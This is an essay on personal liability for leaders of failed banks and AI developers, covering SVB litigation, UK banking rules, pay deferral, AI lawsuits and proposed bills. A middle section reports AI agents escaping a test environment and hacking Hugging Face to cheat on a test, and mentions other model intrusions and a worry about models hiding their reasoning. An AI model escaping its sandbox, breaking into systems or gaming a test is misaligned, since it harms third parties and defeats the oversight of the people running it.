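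Winning at trial does not guarantee payment either. In 2012 a jury ordered three former officers of IndyMac, a California mortgage lender, to pay the FDIC $168.8 million for approving bad loans to housebuilders. The FDIC later settled the case, together with a dispute with the officers' insurers, for $41.975 million. It listed this as its largest recovery from bank leaders in 2014. From 1980 until the late 1990s, American courts also ordered people convicted of crimes at failed banks to repay more than $1 billion, but the FDIC received less than a tenth of it.

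The FDIC pursues claims only if it expects them to be worth the cost. This is a sensible way to spend public money, but a reckless banker with no insurance and few savings may never be sued. A banker with good insurance is more likely to be sued but less likely to pay personally. Since 1986 the program has recovered $10.7 billion and spent $2.6 billion, according to Coates (2026) in *Professional Liability Annual Report for 2025*. But those recoveries include claims against accountants, other banks and many other defendants. In 2025 only $4.4 million came from directors and officers, most of it from the estate of a former chief executive whose bank had failed in 2014.

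### The case against Silicon Valley Bank's leaders

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which mainly served technology companies, collapsed in March 2023. It had invested deposits in long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and over a few days its customers tried to withdraw more than it could pay. In January 2025 the FDIC sued 17 of the bank's former executives and directors for gross negligence (ABA Banking Journal, *FDIC sues former SVB execs over bank closure*, 2025). The FDIC alleged that they ignored the bank's own risk policies to raise short-term profits, and let the bank pay its parent company a $294 million dividend less than three months before it failed (Claims Journal, 2025).

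Bloomberg Law's *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank's Failure* (2025) reports that Judge Noël Wise allowed the FDIC's suit against former SVB executives to proceed in October 2025. The suit was still pending after a related judgment in August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Blocks SVB Parent From Shifting $1.71 Billion Loss to FDIC*, so no court has yet ordered any of these executives to pay.

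The related case began because the FDIC had blocked about $2 billion that SVB's parent company had on deposit at the bank. A trust that succeeded the parent took over the effort to recover the money, and in May 2025 the two sides agreed that the disputed sum was $1.71 billion. The FDIC argued that the parent owed the bank more than that for helping the officers mismanage the bank. Judge Beth Labson Freeman therefore had to decide whether the officers had done anything wrong, even though they were not being sued in this case.

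In February 2026 Judge Freeman ruled that she could hold the former SVB officers to an ordinary negligence standard. Bloomberg Tax's *Ex-SVB Officers Lose FDIC Fight to Use Stronger Liability Shield* (2026) explains that California's business judgment rule, which protects honest business decisions, covers directors but not officers. Freeman ruled for the FDIC in August after a trial. According to Legge's *Court Finds FDIC-R Entitled to Fully Offset SVB Financial Trust's $1.71B Deposit*, she found that the officers had kept buying long-term bonds while they knew the bank was breaking its own limits on interest-rate risk, and had never produced the plan that its policy required for reducing the risk. She also found that they then ended contracts that protected the bank against rising rates, and that the resulting losses on bonds were at least $4.52 billion.

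The bank's written limits made fault much easier to prove. Without them, the officers could have argued that buying long-term bonds was an ordinary business decision that turned out badly. They said they doubted the model used to measure the risk, but Freeman considered this a pretext.

She also found that the finance chief, Daniel Beck, received a record cash bonus of about $1.4 million in 2021, and that the bank did not cut his pay for failures in risk management. The chief executive, Gregory Becker, testified that he had received multimillion-dollar payouts and sold nearly $30 million in stock while regulators lowered their rating of the bank's risk management, according to Law360's *SVB's CEO Was Paid Millions As Risk Rating Slid, Judge Told*. To deter the executives, a small chance of a lawsuit years later would have had to outweigh those immediate rewards.

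Freeman's judgment does not settle the FDIC's own suit. The FDIC will probably have to prove the officers' negligence again, because courts generally do not bind people to findings from a case in which they were not parties. Directors may be harder to hold liable. Freeman criticised their supervision of the officers but found that they were not grossly negligent in approving the dividend.

Williams (2026), in *FDIC won't have to return $1.71 billion to SVB creditors*, reports that the FDIC can keep the $1.71 billion, so the parent company's creditors have so far borne the cost of what the officers did. Even if the FDIC wins its own suit, damages of $4.52 billion would far exceed what the defendants and their insurers could be expected to pay.

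### Naming the responsible manager in Britain

In 2008 the British government helped rescue HBOS, a large lender. The financial regulator eventually fined Peter Cummings £500,000 but fined no other HBOS executive. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had been able to avoid responsibility by pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016.

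A regulator must approve each senior manager before they start. Each manager has a written statement of their responsibilities, and the bank must keep a map showing how these fit together. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulators can fine or ban the senior manager responsible for that part of the business. To do so, they must show that the manager failed to take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

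This largely answers the objection that outsiders cannot tell who was at fault in a large organisation. Someone has accepted responsibility for the area in advance, so the investigation can start with what that person did. This approach also avoids Glynn's problem of making innocent officers pay, because a manager who took reasonable steps is not liable. The original law would have made managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament removed that requirement in 2016.

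The penalties have been rare and fairly small. In 2018 the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined Barclays' chief executive, Jes Staley, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023, in a case closer to a failed safety check, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise a supplier before a disastrous computer migration. TSB had paid £48.65 million, almost 600 times as much. The regulators brought both cases under the personal conduct rules that accompany the regime, not under the statutory duty attached to a manager's area of responsibility.

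Parliament also created a crime with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison. It applies to a senior manager who takes part in a decision that causes a bank to fail, or who does not act to prevent such a decision. The manager must have known at the time that the decision might cause the bank to fail, and their conduct must have fallen far below what anyone could reasonably expect of them.

Nobody had been prosecuted for this offence by 2025. Few British banks have failed since it took effect, and the offence is also hard to prove. Freeman wrote that SVB's officers "either ignored or were unaware of" the risks they were taking. Under the British offence, officers could go to prison for ignoring such risks but not for being unaware of them. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the officers' decision caused the bank to fail, rather than a panic among depositors or a fall in the markets.

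The offence applies only if the bank fails, so someone whose gamble succeeds never faces trial. Liability for a disaster has the same weakness in the release example. The duty to take reasonable steps can apply as soon as a bank breaks a rule, so it may do more to prevent a catastrophe even though its penalties are milder.

Recent reforms have mostly aimed to make the regime cheaper. In July 2025 the Treasury and the two regulators proposed changes intended to halve its burden on firms. The Treasury wanted fewer appointments to need advance approval, and planned to remove the separate rules for certifying less senior staff from legislation. The regulators proposed giving firms more time to seek approval when they replace a senior manager unexpectedly, and planned to finalise their first changes in 2026. Under the proposals, a named person would still answer for each important part of the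 business. Fewer approvals might save money without weakening deterrence much, since an approved manager's reason to be careful is the threat of a later penalty.

In a survey for a PRA review in 2020, about 95 per cent of firms said the regime was having a positive effect on individuals' behaviour. But firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator that its rules are working, and the survey did not measure whether they took fewer dangerous risks.

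### Taking back a banker's pay

Washington Mutual's executives gave up 58 times as much in unpaid compensation as they paid in cash. This suggests a way to penalise leaders without searching for their savings. A bank can hold back part of a bonus for several years and cancel it if the decisions that earned it turn out badly. Until the bonus is paid, the banker does not have the money, so they cannot spend it, give it to a spouse or put it in a trust. If they think the cancellation is unfair, they have to sue the bank.

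Recovering money the banker has already received, usually called clawback, is harder. Since 2015, British rules have required banks to make bonuses subject to clawback for at least seven years after awarding them. But the bank still has to locate the money, and its directors may not want to sue a former colleague.

Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, US regulators can ask the FDIC to wind up a large financial company if its bankruptcy would endanger the wider financial system. The FDIC can then claw back pay from current or former senior executives and directors who were substantially responsible for the failure. It can take back everything they received in the previous two years, including profits from selling the company's stock, and there is no time limit if they committed fraud.

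Under the FDIC's rules, a top executive is presumed responsible unless they show that they acted with reasonable care. The FDIC therefore does not have to prove gross negligence, and it can demand that executives return pay even if they were only ordinarily careless. But it still has to collect the money, which the executive may have spent.

The FDIC has never used this power, because regulators have never wound up a company under that part of the Act. SVB went through the ordinary process for failed banks, and its parent went bankrupt. If the special process had applied to the parent, the FDIC could have tried to recover two years of its leaders' pay and profits on stock sales, including Beck's $1.4 million bonus. A Senate committee voted 21 to 2 in June 2023 for a bill to widen regulators' powers over the pay of failed banks' executives, but that Congress ended without passing it.

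Deferral also has a limit. Suppose a banker can earn a safe bonus of $1 million a year for five years, or $1.5 million a year by taking a risk that has a 20 per cent chance of causing the bank to fail at the end of the fifth year.

| | Safe choice | Risky choice |
|---|---|---|
| Bonuses paid every year | $5m | $7.5m |
| All bonuses held for five years and cancelled if the bank fails | $5m | $6m on average |
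| Same, plus a $10m personal penalty if the bank fails | $5m | $4m on average |

Deferral reduces the advantage of the risky choice, but would remove it only if the chance of failure were above one in three. Cancelling a bonus takes away the reward for a gamble, but it cannot leave the banker with less than if they had earned no bonus. An additional penalty of more than $5 million would change the decision, if the banker could pay it.

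The form of the deferred pay matters too. Deferred shares become worthless if the company fails, but they also rise in value if a gamble succeeds. A pension or a fixed sum of cash pays no more if the gamble succeeds, and if the bank fails, the executive may have to claim it alongside other creditors. Economists call such promises "inside debt". In *Inside Debt and Bank Risk*, van Bekkum (2016) found that American banks whose top officers held more inside debt at the end of 2006 had shares that lost less value and were less volatile in the crisis of 2007 to 2009. These banks were also less likely to get into financial trouble.

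This correlation may partly reflect which banks choose this kind of pay, since cautious boards might prefer to promise large pensions and cautious executives might prefer to accept them. The New England study gives some reason to believe the pay itself matters, because the law there changed what bankers could lose regardless of how cautious they were.

In October 2025 British regulators roughly halved the deferral period for the most senior bankers' bonuses, to four years. Supporters argued that long delays made it harder for British banks to recruit. Bankers may also ask for more salary to make up for pay they might lose, as Hansmann and Kraakman feared with personal liability, and a bank cannot easily take salary back. But four years may be too short for harm that emerges slowly. If DuPont had deferred its executives' 1984 bonuses for four years, it would have paid them in full long before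 anyone outside the company discovered the pollution.

### Telling whether bankers take fewer risks

Researchers could use the shorter British deferral period to test whether deferral works, by comparing the affected banks with similar banks in countries that kept their rules, before and after the change. How often banks exceed their own risk limits, and how long they take to correct it, would be a better measure than bank failures, which would take far too long to observe. SVB was exceeding its own limits on interest-rate risk well before it collapsed, and supervisors can already ask banks for this information. If longer deferral makes bankers more careful, the affected British banks should start exceeding their limits more often than the others.

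Arni and colleagues note that many American states allow the FDIC to sue bank leaders for simple negligence, while others have passed laws that protect them from such suits. Researchers could use this difference to test the effect of personal liability itself, by comparing small banks on either side of a state border in the years before and after one of the states changed its law. They would need to leave out states that changed their laws because their banks were already in trouble, since those banks would have changed anyway.

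Either study would also need data on the managers' wealth and insurance. The most persuasive result would match the pattern in New England, with the largest changes among managers who had the most uninsured wealth to lose. If managers with good insurance changed just as much, reputation or closer supervision would be a more likely explanation than the fear of paying damages.

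## Lawsuits and proposals aimed at leaders of AI developers

When a bank fails, the authorities may have a named manager, written risk limits and the bank's own records to draw on. AI developers face no comparable regime, so most attempts to hold their leaders personally liable have been ordinary tort suits over the deaths or injuries of individuals. The companies can pay for harms of that size, but the suits may show whether courts treat the release of a model as the chief executive's own wrong or only as the company's. That distinction would matter a great deal after a catastrophe the company could not pay for.

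### Suits against founders and chief executives

Character Technologies runs a service where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had used the service heavily, died by suicide. She also sued Google and the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had earlier built chatbots at Google. She alleged that Google had declined to release their work because of safety concerns, and that they left to launch a similar product. Evidence of this would be unusually strong against the founders, because it would show what they knew before they started the company.

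In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims against the companies go ahead. The founders had argued that a Florida court had no power over them, and the judge let Garcia look for evidence on that point. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 without publishing the terms. No court decided whether the founders were personally at fault, and outsiders cannot tell whether they paid anything.

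Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, faces several suits. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* names Altman as an individual, along with ten unidentified employees and ten unidentified investors. They allege that Altman rushed out the GPT-4o model to get ahead of Google and overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test it. According to Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*, they bring seven claims, based on product liability and negligence. They also allege that OpenAI had programmed ChatGPT to refuse requests that infringed copyright, and could have made it end dangerous conversations. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

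Officers are usually liable for torts they direct, and one person can decide to cut a safety test short. Altman could therefore be personally liable if the Raines can prove that he did so before the launch. But they would also have to show that the missing tests would probably have revealed the problem and led OpenAI to fix it, which may be harder than proving that Altman rushed the launch.

*Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) also name Altman. Lines includes a claim for negligent undertaking, which usually means carelessly carrying out a protective task one has taken on. Doe includes one for negligent entrustment, which means handing something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it. Doe's complaint groups Altman with four OpenAI entities and calls them all "OpenAI", but a jury would need to know what Altman himself did before it could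 make him pay.

Both suits also claim strict product liability, but that normally applies to the businesses that make or sell a product. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, doubts that courts will hold even the companies strictly liable if judges see AI as socially useful. Negligence therefore looks like the stronger claim against Altman, though it is still uncertain because the industry has few settled standards for careful testing.

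So far, most rulings in these cases have been about which court should hear them. An order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) records that OpenAI and Altman supported a petition to coordinate the California suits, while Matthew Raine and First County Bank opposed it. The bank represents the estate of a woman whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. Soelberg's own estate sued in federal court. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a judge refused to throw out that suit just because the state case existed.

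*Elizabeth Mall Complaint* (2026) began another case against Altman in a federal court in Florida that July. Altman lives in California, so he could raise the same objection as Character's founders. One judge has dismissed personal claims against Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, but that dispute was about the OpenAI name, according to Courthouse News' *Trademark infringement case against OpenAI can proceed*.

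Even if a court ruled against Altman, he might pay nothing, because OpenAI could afford the damages for one death and could indemnify him if he acted in good faith.

### Whom existing law reaches

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and imposes similar duties and the same maximum penalty for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

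All three laws place these duties on the developer. An individual could in theory be a developer under SB 53, but only by training such a model, and the main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A chief executive doesn't meet that test just by running a company that does. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets a separate penalty for officers. A $1 million fine is 0.001 per cent of the value of a company worth $100 billion.

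Prosecutors might still try to hold officers personally liable. In *People v. Roscoe* (2008), a California appeals court relied on the responsible corporate officer doctrine to uphold civil penalties against individuals whose company had broken rules on underground fuel tanks. Nobody knows whether courts would extend that reasoning to SB 53, and the penalties would be small if they did. The state laws may affect leaders more through the Caremark duty, because the laws give boards something specific to monitor.

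In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) with reduced safeguards. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, reports that about 700 agents took part. Hugging Face chose to work with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. Slabe also cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena concluding that the new state laws arguably did not even require a report of the incident.

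A person who did what OpenAI's agents did would probably face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the published accounts would read like a confession if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". But Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must show the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and that nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to break in. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not rely on the law in its current form.

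### What the bills would change

According to a news release carried by Targeted News Service, senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. It would amend the hacking law. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that a developer would be liable if it failed to use reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator, whoever puts the agent to work, would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage.

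Murphy said that senior executives should face punishment too, possibly including prison. But *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) describes penalties for developers, and *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes liability for developers and operators. To be penalised or held liable, a chief executive would have to fall within the definition of a developer or take part in the company's offence in some other way.

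The level of fault the bill would require is also uncertain. Before the announcement, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that the bill would cover "reckless design". This is a higher standard than "should have known", because it would require proof that someone ignored a danger they were aware of.

A bill's definitions can matter more than its sponsors' press releases. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 bill on product liability, has separate sections on developers and on deployers, who use or operate AI systems. It defines a deployer as "a person", a term that in legislation usually covers both companies and individuals. An executive could still argue that the company was the one using the system.

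Several other proposals are aimed more clearly at companies:

- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* likewise describes suits against developers for damages.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the publication Transformer.
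- Florida's attorney general wants criminal penalties for technology companies whose AI products people use to help commit crimes, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (2026).
- The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, wants strict liability for those who develop and release the most powerful systems, if these cause catastrophic harm. Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, sets out its case.

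Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning some AI development. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs* reports that "entities/developers" who break the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies cannot go to prison, so that penalty must be meant for individuals, though it is less clear whether they would be chief executives, engineers or both.

| Proposal | Who is liable | Mental state | Trigger | Penalty | Could the company cover a leader's penalty? |
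|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and operators; executives possibly | Developers: knew or should have known | Hacking by an agent | Criminal and civil | Fines and damages, possibly; prison, no |
| CLAIM Act draft | Developers | Unclear | Harm to third parties | Damages | Not aimed at leaders |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Developers | Covers unintended acts | Harm to third parties | Civil liability | Not aimed at leaders |
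| Florida proposal | Technology companies | Unclear | Use of AI in a crime | Criminal | Not aimed at leaders |
| Sanders bill | "Entities/developers" | Unclear | Banned development | Up to 20 years in prison | Prison, no |
| Future of Life Institute proposal | Developers | None | Catastrophic harm | Strict liability | Not aimed at leaders |

Only two of these proposals seem likely to expose executives to prison. Senator Hawley's GUARD Act on chatbots and children, which a Senate committee passed unanimously in April 2026, also carries criminal penalties. But *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by his office, describes them as penalties on companies.

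Even if the Hawley–Murphy bill applies to executives, indemnification could weaken it. Delaware law lets a company pay an executive's criminal fine if the executive passes the state's test for indemnification, and one who merely should have known that an agent could hack might well pass. Unless the bill's final text forbids such payments, the fine might deter the executive very little.

### The arguments for going further

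In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) argues from experience as a co-founder of Nutrafol, which sells hair growth supplements. Tsetis now invests in AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI. Tsetis writes that being legally responsible for a product people swallowed was frightening in a useful way, because it led Tsetis to look for dangers not on the safety checklist, make sure bad news arrived early, and accept delays.

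Tsetis proposes holding leaders liable for releasing systems they know to be seriously dangerous, for underfunding safety teams or ignoring their warnings, and for hiding problems. Tsetis thinks it indefensible that AI leaders can make billions from decisions that endanger everyone else while risking nothing themselves, and leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

This is one founder's memory of a company that did well, so it can't show how much of the caution came from the law. The story is also in some tension with the proposal, because food and drug law allows courts to convict an officer who did not know about a violation, which gives officers a reason to look for problems. Tsetis mostly wants to punish leaders who already knew, and under that rule a leader may be safer not hearing about problems.

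The economist Dean Baker thinks existing law would do much to hold AI executives accountable if prosecutors used it. In Resilience's *If the AI executives are driving drunk, we should nail them* (2026), Baker does not trust the current federal government to regulate AI and looks to civil suits and state prosecutors instead. Baker imagines an AI system that hacks a city's traffic lights, falsifies a drug trial or destroys a bank's records, and wants both the companies and the people who run them to fear large payments and possibly prison for such harms.

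But drunk driving is a crime even if the driver gets home safely, because legislators have set an alcohol limit that police can test for. No equivalent limit defines when an AI executive's decision to release a system is criminal, so a prosecutor would have to wait for harm to occur and then prove what the executive was thinking. The Hugging Face incident shows how difficult that can be. Most of Baker's examples are also harms that a large developer could pay for, so they support personal liability less than a catastrophe would.

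Slabe proposes a new corporate crime, modelled on a British offence of failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company had developed and deployed an AI system, even if only for internal use, and that the system caused harm above a set threshold. They would not have to prove that any person had a guilty state of mind. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions, so the trial would focus on its safeguards.

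This answers the problem of proof well, and Slabe argues that a conviction would also harm officers' careers and reputations. A court could put the company on probation and order it to run a supervised compliance programme. But none of this helps much after a disaster that has destroyed the company. Slabe previously led the introduction of Australian workplace manslaughter offences that exposed officers to up to 25 years in prison, so a version with personal penalties is easy to imagine. If that version kept the reversed burden of proof, however, an executive could go to prison for being unable to prove their innocence, which is much harder to defend than convicting a company on the same basis.

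Ohm would rely more on civil law. LaCasse reports that Ohm suggested letting victims sue under the hacking law when an AI agent hacks them, and making developers and deployers strictly liable for serious injuries or deaths linked to such incidents. Slabe has some sympathy for strict liability in tort but not in criminal law, arguing that convicting a careful company would deter useful work and make a conviction mean less.

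Other opponents object to new liability of any kind. Roll Call reports that most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee stressed the need to compete with China. That worry is partly justified, since American prosecutors have little power over Chinese executives. But some of the pressure to hurry comes from competition among American companies, and a rule that applied to all of them would reduce that pressure. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies signed a safety commitment that President Trump called "morally binding", but it carries no legal penalty.

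### Proving what a leader knew

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer interviewed by Johnson, argues that after several incidents in which an agent broke into another company, AI developers can no longer say they did not know their products could do this. Kajunju therefore thinks executives can no longer excuse themselves by saying they did not expect it.

How widely that argument applies depends on what the leader must have known. Suppose a developer plans 10,000 test runs, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance that an agent breaks out. The chief executive can truthfully say that a break-out in any particular run was very unlikely, but the company should expect about five in total, and the chance of at least one is more than 99 per cent. A court that looked at the whole programme could find that the executive knew a break-out would happen.

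Past hacks would be much weaker evidence that a leader knew about a danger nobody had seen before. A leader can know that agents sometimes cheat on tests without knowing that one will help design a weapon. Under the "should have known" standard in the Hawley–Murphy bill, the case would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, which is probably easier to prove than what the leader knew.

Anat Lior, a law professor quoted by Axios, points out that a court can infer fault when a self-driving car runs a red light, without examining its software. That inference works against the company but does not show which manager was careless. Identifying that manager may also get harder. According to 葉, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, warned senators that models might within 12 months develop a language humans cannot understand. Roll Call reports that Hobbhahn recommended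 preserving agents' written reasoning. That record could show whether anyone had reason to notice a problem.

### Fortunes in company shares

Suppose a founder has $20 billion in company shares and $500 million elsewhere. A disaster that bankrupts the company makes the shares worthless, so personal liability can then cost the founder only the other $500 million, about 2 per cent of the original fortune. If the prospect of losing $20 billion did not make the founder careful, the prospect of losing the last $500 million probably won't either.

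The timing of the penalty therefore matters a lot. If a court could take a tenth of the founder's shares for a broken safety rule while the company was still healthy, the penalty would be worth $2 billion. The state should receive the shares, because if the company cancelled them, the other shareholders would own more of it and could use some of that gain to compensate the founder.

Hired executives may hold fewer shares than founders and more of their wealth elsewhere, so ordinary damages threaten them more. The threat of prison deters both groups if prosecutors can prove the offence.

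### Disasters that reach the leader or the courts

Some AI disasters might kill the people who caused them or leave no court able to try anyone. The threat of damages does very little to deter leaders who already risk death. Those who go ahead anyway presumably think that the danger is small or that somebody else will build the system if they don't.

Penalties that apply only after a disaster do little to deter someone who thinks it won't happen. Suppose the true chance of disaster is 5 per cent but the chief executive believes it is 0.1 per cent. A $500 million penalty after the disaster feels to the executive like an expected loss of $500,000. If the same penalty applied to skipping a required test, with a 50 per cent chance of detection, it would feel like $250 million whatever the executive believed about the danger. A regulator can raise the chance of detection with more inspections,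 but it may never persuade a confident executive that a model is dangerous.

This difficulty should not entirely rule out liability after harm. Most companies could not come close to paying for an accident that did $300 billion of damage, but the courts would still be able to function after one.

### How much harm the law waits for

Five of the six proposals in the table would apply mainly after something has gone wrong. The Hawley–Murphy bill would also let prosecutors pursue attempts and conspiracies, but those crimes normally require intent, so they would rarely cover something an agent did unexpectedly.

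Penalizing leaders after a small harm is much better than waiting for a large one. When an agent breaks into one company's computers, its developer is still solvent, its leaders' shares still have value, and a penalty can change what they do next. The Future of Life Institute's rule would apply only after a catastrophe. Tsalidis describes the potential harm as more than any victim, deployer or insurer could absorb, but many developers could not absorb it either. Slabe's threshold would create a similar problem if legislators set it too high, because near misses would go unpunished.

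The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would require companies to be able to shut down or slow their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). An inspector could check the shutdown system before any harm occurred. As described, the duty belongs to the company, but Congress could also make a named executive responsible for it, as Britain does for senior bankers.

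### Signed certificates, stop orders and concealment

In the United States, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports. A chief executive who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison. A similar law for AI could require the chief executive to certify before each major release that the company had run certain tests, disclosed the results and reported every known incident.

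A certificate makes the leader's knowledge easier to prove, because prosecutors would only have to show that the leader knew the statement was false, not that the leader foresaw what the model would do. It also applies before any harm occurs. But a signature alone does not prove knowledge. Richard Scrushy, the head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Sarbanes–Oxley certification rule. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although several of his former finance chiefs had admitted fraud.

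The law could reduce that problem by requiring the signer to make reasonable enquiries first, with a civil penalty for carelessness and prison only for knowing lies. The wording would also matter, because investigators can check whether a company ran a particular test, but an overconfident executive could sincerely sign an opinion such as "this model is safe".

Penalties for concealment would work similarly. Executives know whether they read a report about an earlier break-out and told staff to keep quiet, even though they may not know what a model will do next. At DuPont, such a penalty could have applied decades before the company paid for its pollution. SB 53 already bars developers from making some false statements, so legislators could add a personal penalty for leaders who knowingly cause their company to make one.

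A rule against concealment would miss problems that nobody has noticed. According to Slabe, Anthropic found three intrusions by its models only when it reviewed its own tests after the Hugging Face breach. The rule therefore also needs a duty to look for problems, or companies could avoid trouble by keeping poor records. It needs to protect employees who report what they see, too, since they may be the only people outside the leadership who know what the leaders were told.

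A regulator could go further and send the chief executive a stop order by name. A chief executive who received the order and carried on could hardly claim not to know about the danger. The warning letter to John Park about rats in his warehouse had much the same effect. But the regulator would have to spot the danger in time, and a court would have to be able to review the order quickly in case the regulator was wrong.

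All three designs can work before a disaster, so they do not depend on the company being solvent or the courts functioning afterwards. They do not by themselves solve the problem of large shareholdings. A $1 million fine for a false certificate would do little to deter the founder with $20 billion, and it would take the threat of prison or the loss of shares to do so.

They would also do nothing about a leader who runs every required test, honestly reports alarming results and releases the model anyway. To stop that, a law would have to specify which results make a release illegal. Sanders's bill doesn't need to specify them because it would ban a whole category of development. Such a ban is easier to enforce if the category is clear, but it also rules out whatever that work might have achieved safely.
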